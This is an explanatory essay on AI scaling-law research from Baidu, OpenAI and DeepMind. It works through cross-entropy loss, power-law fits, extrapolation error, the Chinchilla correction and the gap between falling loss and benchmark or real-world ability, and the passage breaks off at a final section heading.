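# What AI developers' own scaling-law research tests and does not test

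## What a scaling law measures, and the chain from loss to transformative AI

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data it trained on, or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. For language models, the measure of performance is nearly always the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text. AI companies wrote the best-known scaling-law studies, and people who expect AI to remake the economy often cite them. But a curve of loss against computing power doesn't measure AI's effects on jobs or laboratory research, so inferring those effects from it requires further evidence.

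### Computing the loss by hand

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, software runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. All later training, such as reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, is called post-training.

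Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used an early version of this task when he had people guess the next character of English texts to estimate how unpredictable English is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, point out that developers now train language models to do well at essentially the same guessing game.

Suppose a text reads "She drank her tea", and a model has seen only "She". Three tokens follow. For each, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

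| Token that came next | Probability | Negative logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| drank | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| her | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| tea | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The average of the last column, 2.53, is the loss (short for cross-entropy loss, and sometimes called log-perplexity). Its exponential, 12.6, is the perplexity, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

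Now suppose a larger model gives "tea" a probability of 0.50. The loss drops to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10. Raising "drank" from 0.01 to 0.02 would have lowered the loss by the same amount, so you can't tell from the average which change happened. In real text, predicting some tokens depends on spelling and predicting others depends on following an argument, and the loss averages over all of them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, therefore describes the loss as a metric of next-token prediction, not of success at tasks.

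Losses are also comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems were much harder for a single model to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. To compare four models that used different tokens, they had to convert each model's loss to loss per character.

### Power laws and the floor under them

Loss tends to fall with scale along a power law, so multiplying scale by a fixed factor multiplies loss by another fixed factor. The formula is L = A × X^(−α), where L is loss, A is a constant, X is parameters, data or compute, and the exponent α sets how steeply loss falls. The relation is a straight line on axes where each step is a tenfold change.

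The broadest early evidence came from Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched at every size for the model that did best on examples kept out of training. This used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four problems, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, where theory had mostly suggested 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the error without increasing the exponent. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words gave almost the same exponent, about 0.066.

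That is a shallow slope. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4.5 percent, and halving the loss would take some 36,000 times as much data, if the line held that far. For the Baidu image classifiers, whose error rate fell with an exponent of 0.309, about nine times as much would do. (The general rule, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give it, is a factor of 2^(1/α).)

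Some of the larger Baidu runs landed above the line. The team took this as a sign of bad hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that researchers choose before training. After they searched for better ones, the word models came back to the line or just above it. Later work supports their explanation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying 4, 16, 64 or 256 hyperparameter settings at each size. They could not see a usable law with 4 or 16 settings, and they got an accurate one only with 256. So a scaling law describes well-tuned models. This makes it harder to refute, because a point above the line may mean that the law has failed or that the hyperparameters were poor.

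Loss can't follow a power law down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model. Hestness and colleagues sketched a curve with three stages: guessing when data is scarce, then the power law, then a flat stage that they had not yet reached in any real application. The usual formula therefore adds a constant, L∞, to the power law: L = L∞ + A × X^(−α). *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls L∞ the irreducible loss and the remainder the reducible loss.

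They could estimate the floor for images but not for language, even with data from the largest models of the time. The floor for language remains hard to estimate because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains, the loss alone does not show how much of it is irreducible, and finding out requires asking humans. Scheibner and colleagues found that web text keeps getting more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. For models of computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a floor near zero under one formula and a much higher one under another. Any figure quoted for the irreducible loss of English is a fitted constant.

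### Compute and extrapolation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, which OpenAI's first scaling study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), used. Running the model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same amount of compute could train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more, and the split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

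Extrapolation means fitting a curve to small training runs and using it to predict the loss of a larger one. Errors in the fit matter more the further the curve is extended. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2 percent at ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and by about 10 percent at ten thousand times. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss adds to the error. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied so widely.

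### Fits and predictions

A power law with an adjustable constant fits almost any smooth set of points, and a researcher who already has all the points can choose the formula and leave out runs that don't fit. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the next run. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) gives an example from an image model. Over the first 500 million training examples, curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were almost identical, and the curve with 0.24 fit best. But the curve with 0.40 best predicted the results between one and two billion examples, which the fit had not used.

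Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), curves for two training methods captured the general trend, but one became inaccurate before ten times the compute used to fit it, and the other before thirty times. The curves predicted that one method would overtake the other at 4,000 to 5,000 exaFLOP, but it did so at 200 to 300.

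A scaling law's successful prediction is stronger evidence when it could have failed publicly. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a law to particle physics runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The law's predictions were off by at most 0.66 percent. This shows that extrapolation over two orders of magnitude can work, at least for that kind of data and with careful tuning at every size.

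The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss that OpenAI made shortly after the training run began, based on models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Such a forecast is better evidence than a curve drawn after the result is known. A forecast published before anyone has the result is better still, because outsiders cannot count the failed predictions that developers left unpublished.

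### Four links to transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, writes that most newcomers misunderstand the phrase, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. On the six measures of human well-being and empowerment that Muehlhauser charted, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

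To get from a scaling law to AI of that kind, an argument has to pass through four claims:

1. More scale gives lower loss.
2. Lower loss gives better benchmark scores.
3. Better scores mean ability at real work.
4. That ability transforms research or the economy.

Scaling laws directly address only link 1. The right test is to vary scale while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, forecast the loss of a larger model, and then train that model. Pooling models from different developers makes the result harder to interpret. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted power laws to 32 models and found that on Wikipedia text the fit accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation within each model family but only 84 percent across all of them. They also argue that at very large sizes the loss falls more slowly than a power law implies, which would count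 against link 1. A chart of loss by release date is a poor test, because newer models differ in data and method as well as scale. Raschka welcomed such a chart from OpenAI in November 2026 but wanted to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Link 2 concerns downstream tasks, meaning exams, coding problems and anything else besides predicting the next token. Evidence for this link would be a forecast of scores on named benchmarks, with misses reported as well as hits. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same. The correspondence breaks when the data changes, and changing the data is one of the main ways developers improve their models. Lourie and colleagues also cite a count in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. Some tasks show emergent abilities, which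 are absent in small models but present in large ones, and which extrapolation would have missed. Others show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, makes such cases harder to see and does not explain them.

Post-training and test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while working on an answer) can both raise a score without any improvement in the base model. A rising score alone therefore does not show that a falling loss caused the increase.

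Testing link 3 requires giving the systems real assignments and having the people who would normally pay for the work judge the results. Benchmark questions are mostly short, clear and quick to grade, and much paid work is none of these. It would also help to know whether higher-scoring models do the job better, since a benchmark could rank models correctly and still overstate what all of them can do.

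Karnofsky's more detailed definition gives concrete criteria for the end of the chain. One is AI that could, unaided, do everything human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. Another is AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or the work that earned more than half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers. The second criterion describes what AI could do, so it belongs to link 3, and a system might meet it years before output or wages changed. Karnofsky thought such a system would quite likely bring about the transition but said that neither definition strictly implies the other. Evidence for link 4 has to come from outside the model, from figures for economic output or the pace of discovery.

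*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) goes from loss to transformative AI without using benchmarks. Because a scaling law predicts only loss, the two assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. The reducible loss measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text. To be 99 percent sure, that judge needs about 4.5 divided by the reducible loss, or 450 tokens when the reducible loss is 0.01. Human judges need more tokens, by a factor that Barnett and Besiroglu guess is roughly between 10 and 290. A model needs a lower loss to stay undetectable over a longer text, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss. They treat the result as an upper bound, because a machine can do a job very well without doing it the way people do. In the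 forum post that introduced the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the writer called it very speculative and thought it would most likely turn out useless for forecasting. The calculation also requires subtracting the irreducible loss from the total, and nobody has a firm figure for the irreducible loss of English.

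## OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws

The Baidu team had mainly varied the amount of training data. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of language models that varied model size, data and compute, and used the results to work out how a developer should allocate a growing compute budget. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended the loss trend to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In October, Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, looked for similar laws in images, video and mathematics. Kaplan and his nine co-authors on the January study all co-wrote the GPT-3 paper too, so these papers are not independent replications.

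### Three power laws

Nearly all the models in the January study were Transformers, the type of neural network most language models still use. They ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, which are the numbers a model stores to represent each token in its vocabulary and each position in the text. Models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when the team counted embeddings, but nearly all fell on a single curve when it excluded them.

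The training text, WebText2, came from web pages whose links on Reddit had received at least three points from other users. It held about 23 billion tokens, and the team also trained on subsets as small as 22 million. The team mainly measured loss on text kept out of training, averaged over passages of 1,024 tokens. They reported no exam scores or other downstream results, so the study tests only link 1 of the chain (more scale gives lower loss).

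Each of the three laws describes the loss when only one factor limits the model's performance. Compute is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| What limits the model | Law | Doubling it multiplies loss by | Halving the loss takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 0.95 | about 9,000 times as many |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500 times as many |
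| Compute, C | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 0.97 | about 1 million times as much |

The factor of a million for halving the loss is 2^(1/0.050), or 2^20, and it is very sensitive to the exponent. Most runs used the same batch size (the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters), which wasted some compute, so the team estimated the least compute that would have reached each loss. The exponent of 0.050 comes from these estimates. Without this adjustment, the exponent is 0.057, and halving the loss would take only about 190,000 times as much compute.

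Neither number is a forecast. The parameter law gives the largest model in the study a loss of about 2.3. Halving that would bring it to 1.15, but the team expected its laws to fail at around 1.7.

The evidence behind the three laws is uneven. The parameter law covers model sizes that vary by a factor of roughly two million. The data law covers dataset sizes that vary by a factor of about a thousand, and it comes from training a single model design with about 700 million parameters on different portions of WebText2. The team excluded models with only one layer from the parameter and compute fits. It also excluded the largest models from the parameter fit because their training had not fully converged (reached the point where the loss nearly stops falling), but reported that including these largest models changed the results only marginally.

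Within this range, the design of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, was a little higher than on WebText2 but fell in parallel with it as models grew. That makes it less likely that the larger models had only learned the quirks of pages popular on Reddit.

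### Larger models, not much more text

A small model's loss falls quickly per unit of compute at first, then flattens out at a limit set by the model's size. A large model takes more compute per token, but its loss falls more with each token. To find the compute-optimal model size, Kaplan and colleagues compared the learning curves of many models and picked the size with the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

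The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. So with ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. With a billion times the compute, the model should be nearly four million times larger and the text only about 270 times longer. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes allocating compute between model size and data as the core of scaling laws.

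The advice went against the normal practice of training a model until it had nearly converged. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it was better to stop when the loss was still about 10 percent above the converged value. Compared with stopping at 2 percent, stopping there would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger and 65 percent less compute. They concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." The exact size wasn't critical, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20 percent more compute.

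DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected OpenAI's ratio of model size to training data in 2022, in favour of much more data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference to OpenAI using small models and not counting embedding parameters.

The January study also gave one formula for the combined effect of size and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

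Here N_c, D_c and the two exponents are fitted constants. The formula reduces to the parameter law when D is very large, because the second term vanishes, and to the data law when N is very large. Between these extremes, it can be used to estimate how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training text so closely that the model predicts new text less well. To avoid this, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data.

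The fit was excellent except on the smallest dataset, but the formula predicts new runs less well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used it to predict runs with other ratios. On average, the formula accounted for 50 percent of the variation, compared with 78 percent for the Chinchilla formula. The main problem was bias in the formula's predictions, not noise in the estimated constants.

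Kaplan and colleagues checked their laws against each other. From the shape of the learning curves, they calculated that the compute exponent should be 0.054 and that the best model size should grow as C^0.71. The directly measured values were 0.050 and 0.73. The values agree well, but both pairs came from the same runs, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen with a larger model.

### Where the laws contradict each other

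The laws can't all hold indefinitely, and the January paper estimates where they must fail. Under the recommended split, the amount of text only about doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. According to the data law, that much extra text can lower the loss by about 7 percent, but the compute law predicts a drop of about 11 percent. If both trends are extended far enough, they cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than any model could reach with the text it was trained on.

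Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 per token. They warned that small changes in the exponents could move these values by a factor of ten either way. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of language. Their data don't directly support this because none of their curves had begun to flatten.

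Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict with small images and suggested a more ordinary explanation. Larger models learn more from each token, but the data law limits what any model can learn from a given amount of data. As models grow, their learning curves approach that limit, until there is little left to gain from learning faster. The compute line would then bend and follow the data line. In *the scaling inconsistency*, the blogger nostalgebraist took this argument to mean that dataset size, rather than model size, would soon limit performance. Henighan and colleagues were more cautious about the timing, because changing one exponent by 5 percent moved the crossing a long way, but they said the best ratio of model size to data might eventually change.

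In an appendix of caveats to the January paper, the team wrote that it had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, and that without one, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted." It had not studied small datasets thoroughly or tried different methods of preventing overfitting, and it may have failed to tune an important hyperparameter. It also had not tried higher learning rates (larger parameter updates) in runs that stop before convergence. This last gap matters because the paper's main advice is to stop before convergence.

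Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explains their laws as molecular theory explains the gas law, and researchers are still working on one. One early proposal tied the exponents to the number of dimensions along which the data varies. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) splits the loss into the gains that come from each additional token of preceding text, and examines how those gains grow as a model learns to use longer contexts.

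Kaplan and colleagues left open whether continued improvement in loss would make models better at language tasks, and wrote that this would be important to investigate. They also thought a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in ability, just as smooth growth in an economy's total output doesn't show which technologies produced it.

The 2020 laws relate parameters and the amount of text from a fixed source to loss on more text from that source. This is narrower than what "scaling" now suggests. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that since GPT-3, people in the industry have also applied the word to data quality, reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

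### Images, video and mathematics

Similar power laws hold for other kinds of data, so the laws probably do not depend on some peculiarity of English. Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case the model predicted a sequence one piece at a time, as a language model does. Power laws fitted the results well once the researchers added a constant for the irreducible loss. The loss fell faster than in language, with compute exponents between 0.10 and 0.19 for the raw images. This is broad support for link 1, although some very small models did not fit the trend.

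The best model size again grew as roughly C^0.7, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75 across domains. The team had not expected the exponents to be so similar and took this as a sign that the advice to favour larger models was general. But the team again left out embeddings when counting parameters and reused much of the earlier method, so agreement between domains can't reveal an error that all of them share.

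The loss curves for images bent visibly, so the team could also make the first good estimate of the floor they were approaching. The table shows this floor, the irreducible loss, for a whole image at three resolutions, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the compute needed to come within one nat of it.

| Image size in pixels | Irreducible loss per image | Compute to come within one nat |
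| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 8 | 602 nats | about 2,000 petaflop-days |
| 16 × 16 | 2,026 nats | about 2 × 10^10 petaflop-days |
| 32 × 32 | 6,806 nats | about 3 × 10^26 petaflop-days |

Models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of the lowest possible loss on the smallest images, making them nearly perfect models of those low-resolution pictures. Even for 32 × 32 thumbnails, matching that result would take an impractical amount of compute. Henighan and colleagues noted that practical tasks do not require a perfect model of images.

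Treating the constant as the true unpredictability of the images assumes that a large enough Transformer with unlimited data would model them exactly. Encouragingly, the data and compute trends for the 8 × 8 images gave similar floors, 599 and 602 nats. The language curve had no visible bend from which to estimate a floor.

The October study also examined link 2 of the chain (lower loss gives better benchmark scores). The team gave each of its 32 × 32 image models a new output layer and trained them further to sort photographs into categories. The error rate fell as a power law in model size, and it kept falling even for models well above 10 million parameters, whose loss on generating images was already close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the last small improvements in loss contain a good deal of meaningful information.

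That is encouraging for link 2, but if a barely visible drop in loss can bring a large gain in classification, you cannot judge from the size of the drop how much better the model will be at a task. The gains also came after extra training on labelled examples, and for small models pretraining gave almost no advantage over training from scratch.

The team trained models on math problems up to a certain difficulty and then tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better, but models of different sizes with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones, so size helped only by lowering the loss. This fits the idea that loss is a good summary of what a model can do when the data is held fixed.

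The team left a small exception out of its main trends. On two kinds of probability problem, larger models had a worse loss than some smaller ones but got more answers right. This can happen because a few confident mistakes add a lot to the average loss.

### GPT-3: the loss trend and the tasks

Brown and colleagues wrote that they followed the January scaling study in training GPT-3, using much larger models and far fewer tokens than was typical. They trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, so the largest was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

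The loss continued to follow a power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure, if any. The January law had been published four months earlier, so this is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to finished runs. However, it wasn't a clean test of the same law, because 60 percent of the text now came from a filtered version of Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages) and the passages were twice as long. Only the slope therefore carried over. The October paper, which uses the GPT-3 results, gives an exponent of 0.048 for language.

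The largest run took about 3,600 petaflop-days, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. This was within a factor of three of the 10,000 petaflop-days at which OpenAI had predicted, only months earlier in January, that the laws would break down. The predicted breakdown point was uncertain by a factor of ten, so the absence of a clear bend is evidence against the low end of that range but does not establish where the laws fail.

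Brown and colleagues also took up the question that the January study had left open. They acknowledged the worry that a falling loss might only mean that models were picking up "spurious details" of the training text, so they tested all eight models on a wide range of language tasks. In the few-shot setting, a model is given some worked examples of a task (typically 10 to 100) in its input and then has to complete a new one, with no change to its parameters. The models differed in size but were trained on the same data, which is the right design for testing link 2. However, the team did not forecast particular scores.

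Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, although Brown and colleagues cautioned against treating this average as a rigorous measure. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the largest model scored 86.4 percent, compared with a previous best of 68.0. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also rose smoothly with size. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3's text was clearly better than that of its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, and showed signs of capturing concepts that GPT-2 had missed.

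Other tasks hardly moved. In a test called WiC, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest model scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, and rewording the question several ways did not help. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All seven smaller models scored about 33 percent, which is chance, and the largest did noticeably better only on the third of the test's three parts. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word: the largest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. (That task is harder than it looks for a system that reads whole words and word fragments instead of letters.)

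Arithmetic improved suddenly with model size. The model with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right and under 10 percent of three-digit ones, while the model with 175 billion got 100 percent and 80 percent right. The parameter law predicts that this increase in size would lower the loss by about 18 percent, but no one could have predicted the jump in addition from that figure.

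Henighan and colleagues later tested the same family of models on a single question, 6 times 4. The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models gave more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave a high probability to 24. The probability of the right answer rose smoothly with model size, but a test that only marks answers right or wrong would have shown no improvement until near the largest models.

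Some of the test questions had also turned up in the training text, a problem called contamination. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove the overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They rescored each benchmark using only questions that did not appear to overlap with the training text, and most scores barely changed. They marked two benchmarks as doubtful and dropped several others that were almost entirely in the training text.

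In one experiment closer to real work, about 80 people per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 76 percent of the time for the smallest model and 52 percent for the largest, where guessing would give 50. This is still weak evidence for link 3 (better scores mean ability at real work), because the readers judged who had written each article, not how good it was, and GPT-3 had no access to the facts of the events it described, which would matter to an editor. None of the three papers tests link 4, the effect on research or the economy.

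After reporting these gains, Brown and colleagues expressed doubts about the method itself. Pretraining gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. They suggested that a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as predicting text. The model had also been trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, but not on video or physical interaction. They suspected that it did poorly on WiC and ANLI because a model that processes text only from left to right is badly suited to comparing two sentences.

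*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, says that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers will probably have to add something else. Its suggestions include learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images. Developers have since used all three. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

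## DeepMind's Chinchilla correction

After GPT-3, developers kept making language models larger without training them on more text. By early 2022, five of the largest had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and their developers had trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. That March, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. DeepMind had recently built one of them, Gopher. The team calculated that a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would perform better for the same compute. They tested this by training such a model, called Chinchilla.

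| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Three estimates from 400 runs

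The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They trained models of the same size for several lengths of time and matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length. They then used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split between model size and data from these runs.

One method compared models along their training curves. The team trained each model size, up to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Then, at 1,500 different amounts of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.

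Another method was to fix the compute budget and vary the model size. The team did this at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Within each budget, the larger the model, the fewer tokens it was trained on. The final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the team fitted a parabola to estimate the size with the lowest loss.

The remaining method was to fit one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

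L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by its limited training data.

You can use a little calculus to find the best split from the formula. Adding 1 percent to the parameters lowers the size term by about 0.34 percent. With compute fixed, it also means about 1 percent fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about 0.28 percent. At the best split these two changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is compute.

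| Method | Best size grows as | Best data grows as | Tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 21 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 27 trillion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 94 trillion |

All three exponents for model size are far below OpenAI's 0.73. They imply that a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about three times larger. The team repeated the fixed-budget analysis on a collection of web pages and on computer code, and got model-size exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

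Hoffmann and colleagues described the three sets of predictions as comparable. The exponents are similar, but for a model with a trillion parameters the formula calls for about four times as much text as the other two methods, a disagreement that turned out to be a sign of a mistake.

For Gopher's compute, the three methods put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose 70 billion. This tested their prediction, since the smaller model might have done worse than Gopher, but they predicted only that it would perform better, not by how much. The test also didn't isolate the effect of the split between model size and training data, because Chinchilla had a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the changes to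 the optimizer and the stored copy alone clearly improved results.

A smaller comparison in the paper's appendix is better controlled. At 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.7 billion parameters according to OpenAI's law and 2.9 billion according to DeepMind's training-curve method. The team trained a model of about each size with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one performed better.

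### A small gap in loss, a large gap in exam scores

The fitted formula gives a predicted loss for both of DeepMind's large models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, and its extra training text lowers it by 0.088, so its predicted loss is 0.057 lower overall, or about 3 percent. For Gopher, α times the size term is 0.018 and β times the data term is 0.070, so the two are far from balanced.

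MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25 percent. Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent. Forecasters had expected the best score to be about 57 percent by June 2022 and 63 percent by June 2023.

Nothing in the formula turns 0.057 into 7.6 points. You put in parameters and tokens and get out a loss, and exam scores don't appear anywhere. To predict the exam result, the team would have needed a second curve relating loss to MMLU scores, fitted to other models before Chinchilla's result was known, and they did not fit one. The same small difference in loss also went with very different changes on other tests:

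| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 | 10.7 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 75.1 | 86.8 | 11.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ten examples given | 43.7 | 66.7 | 23.0 |

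The gains were uneven even within MMLU, where Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. In college mathematics, accuracy fell from 37 to 32 percent.

The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00, only 0.009 above Gopher's, but GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, 16 points below Gopher. That loss gap is about a sixth of the one between Gopher and Chinchilla, yet the MMLU gap is twice as large. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different text, so strictly the formula's constants don't apply to it. But the same problem affects any comparison of different developers' models by size and token count.

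Chinchilla's improvement in loss also varied by type of text. It predicted every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources, better than Gopher did, but its loss per byte was about 3 percent lower on general web pages and 16 percent lower on old books from Project Gutenberg. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of the improvement might be due to test text appearing in the training data, since Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

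The Chinchilla study is strong evidence for link 1 of the chain (more scale gives lower loss), because it shows how to get a lower loss from a given amount of compute. It also provides some evidence for link 2 (lower loss gives better benchmark scores), but it doesn't establish how much scores improve for a given drop in loss.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

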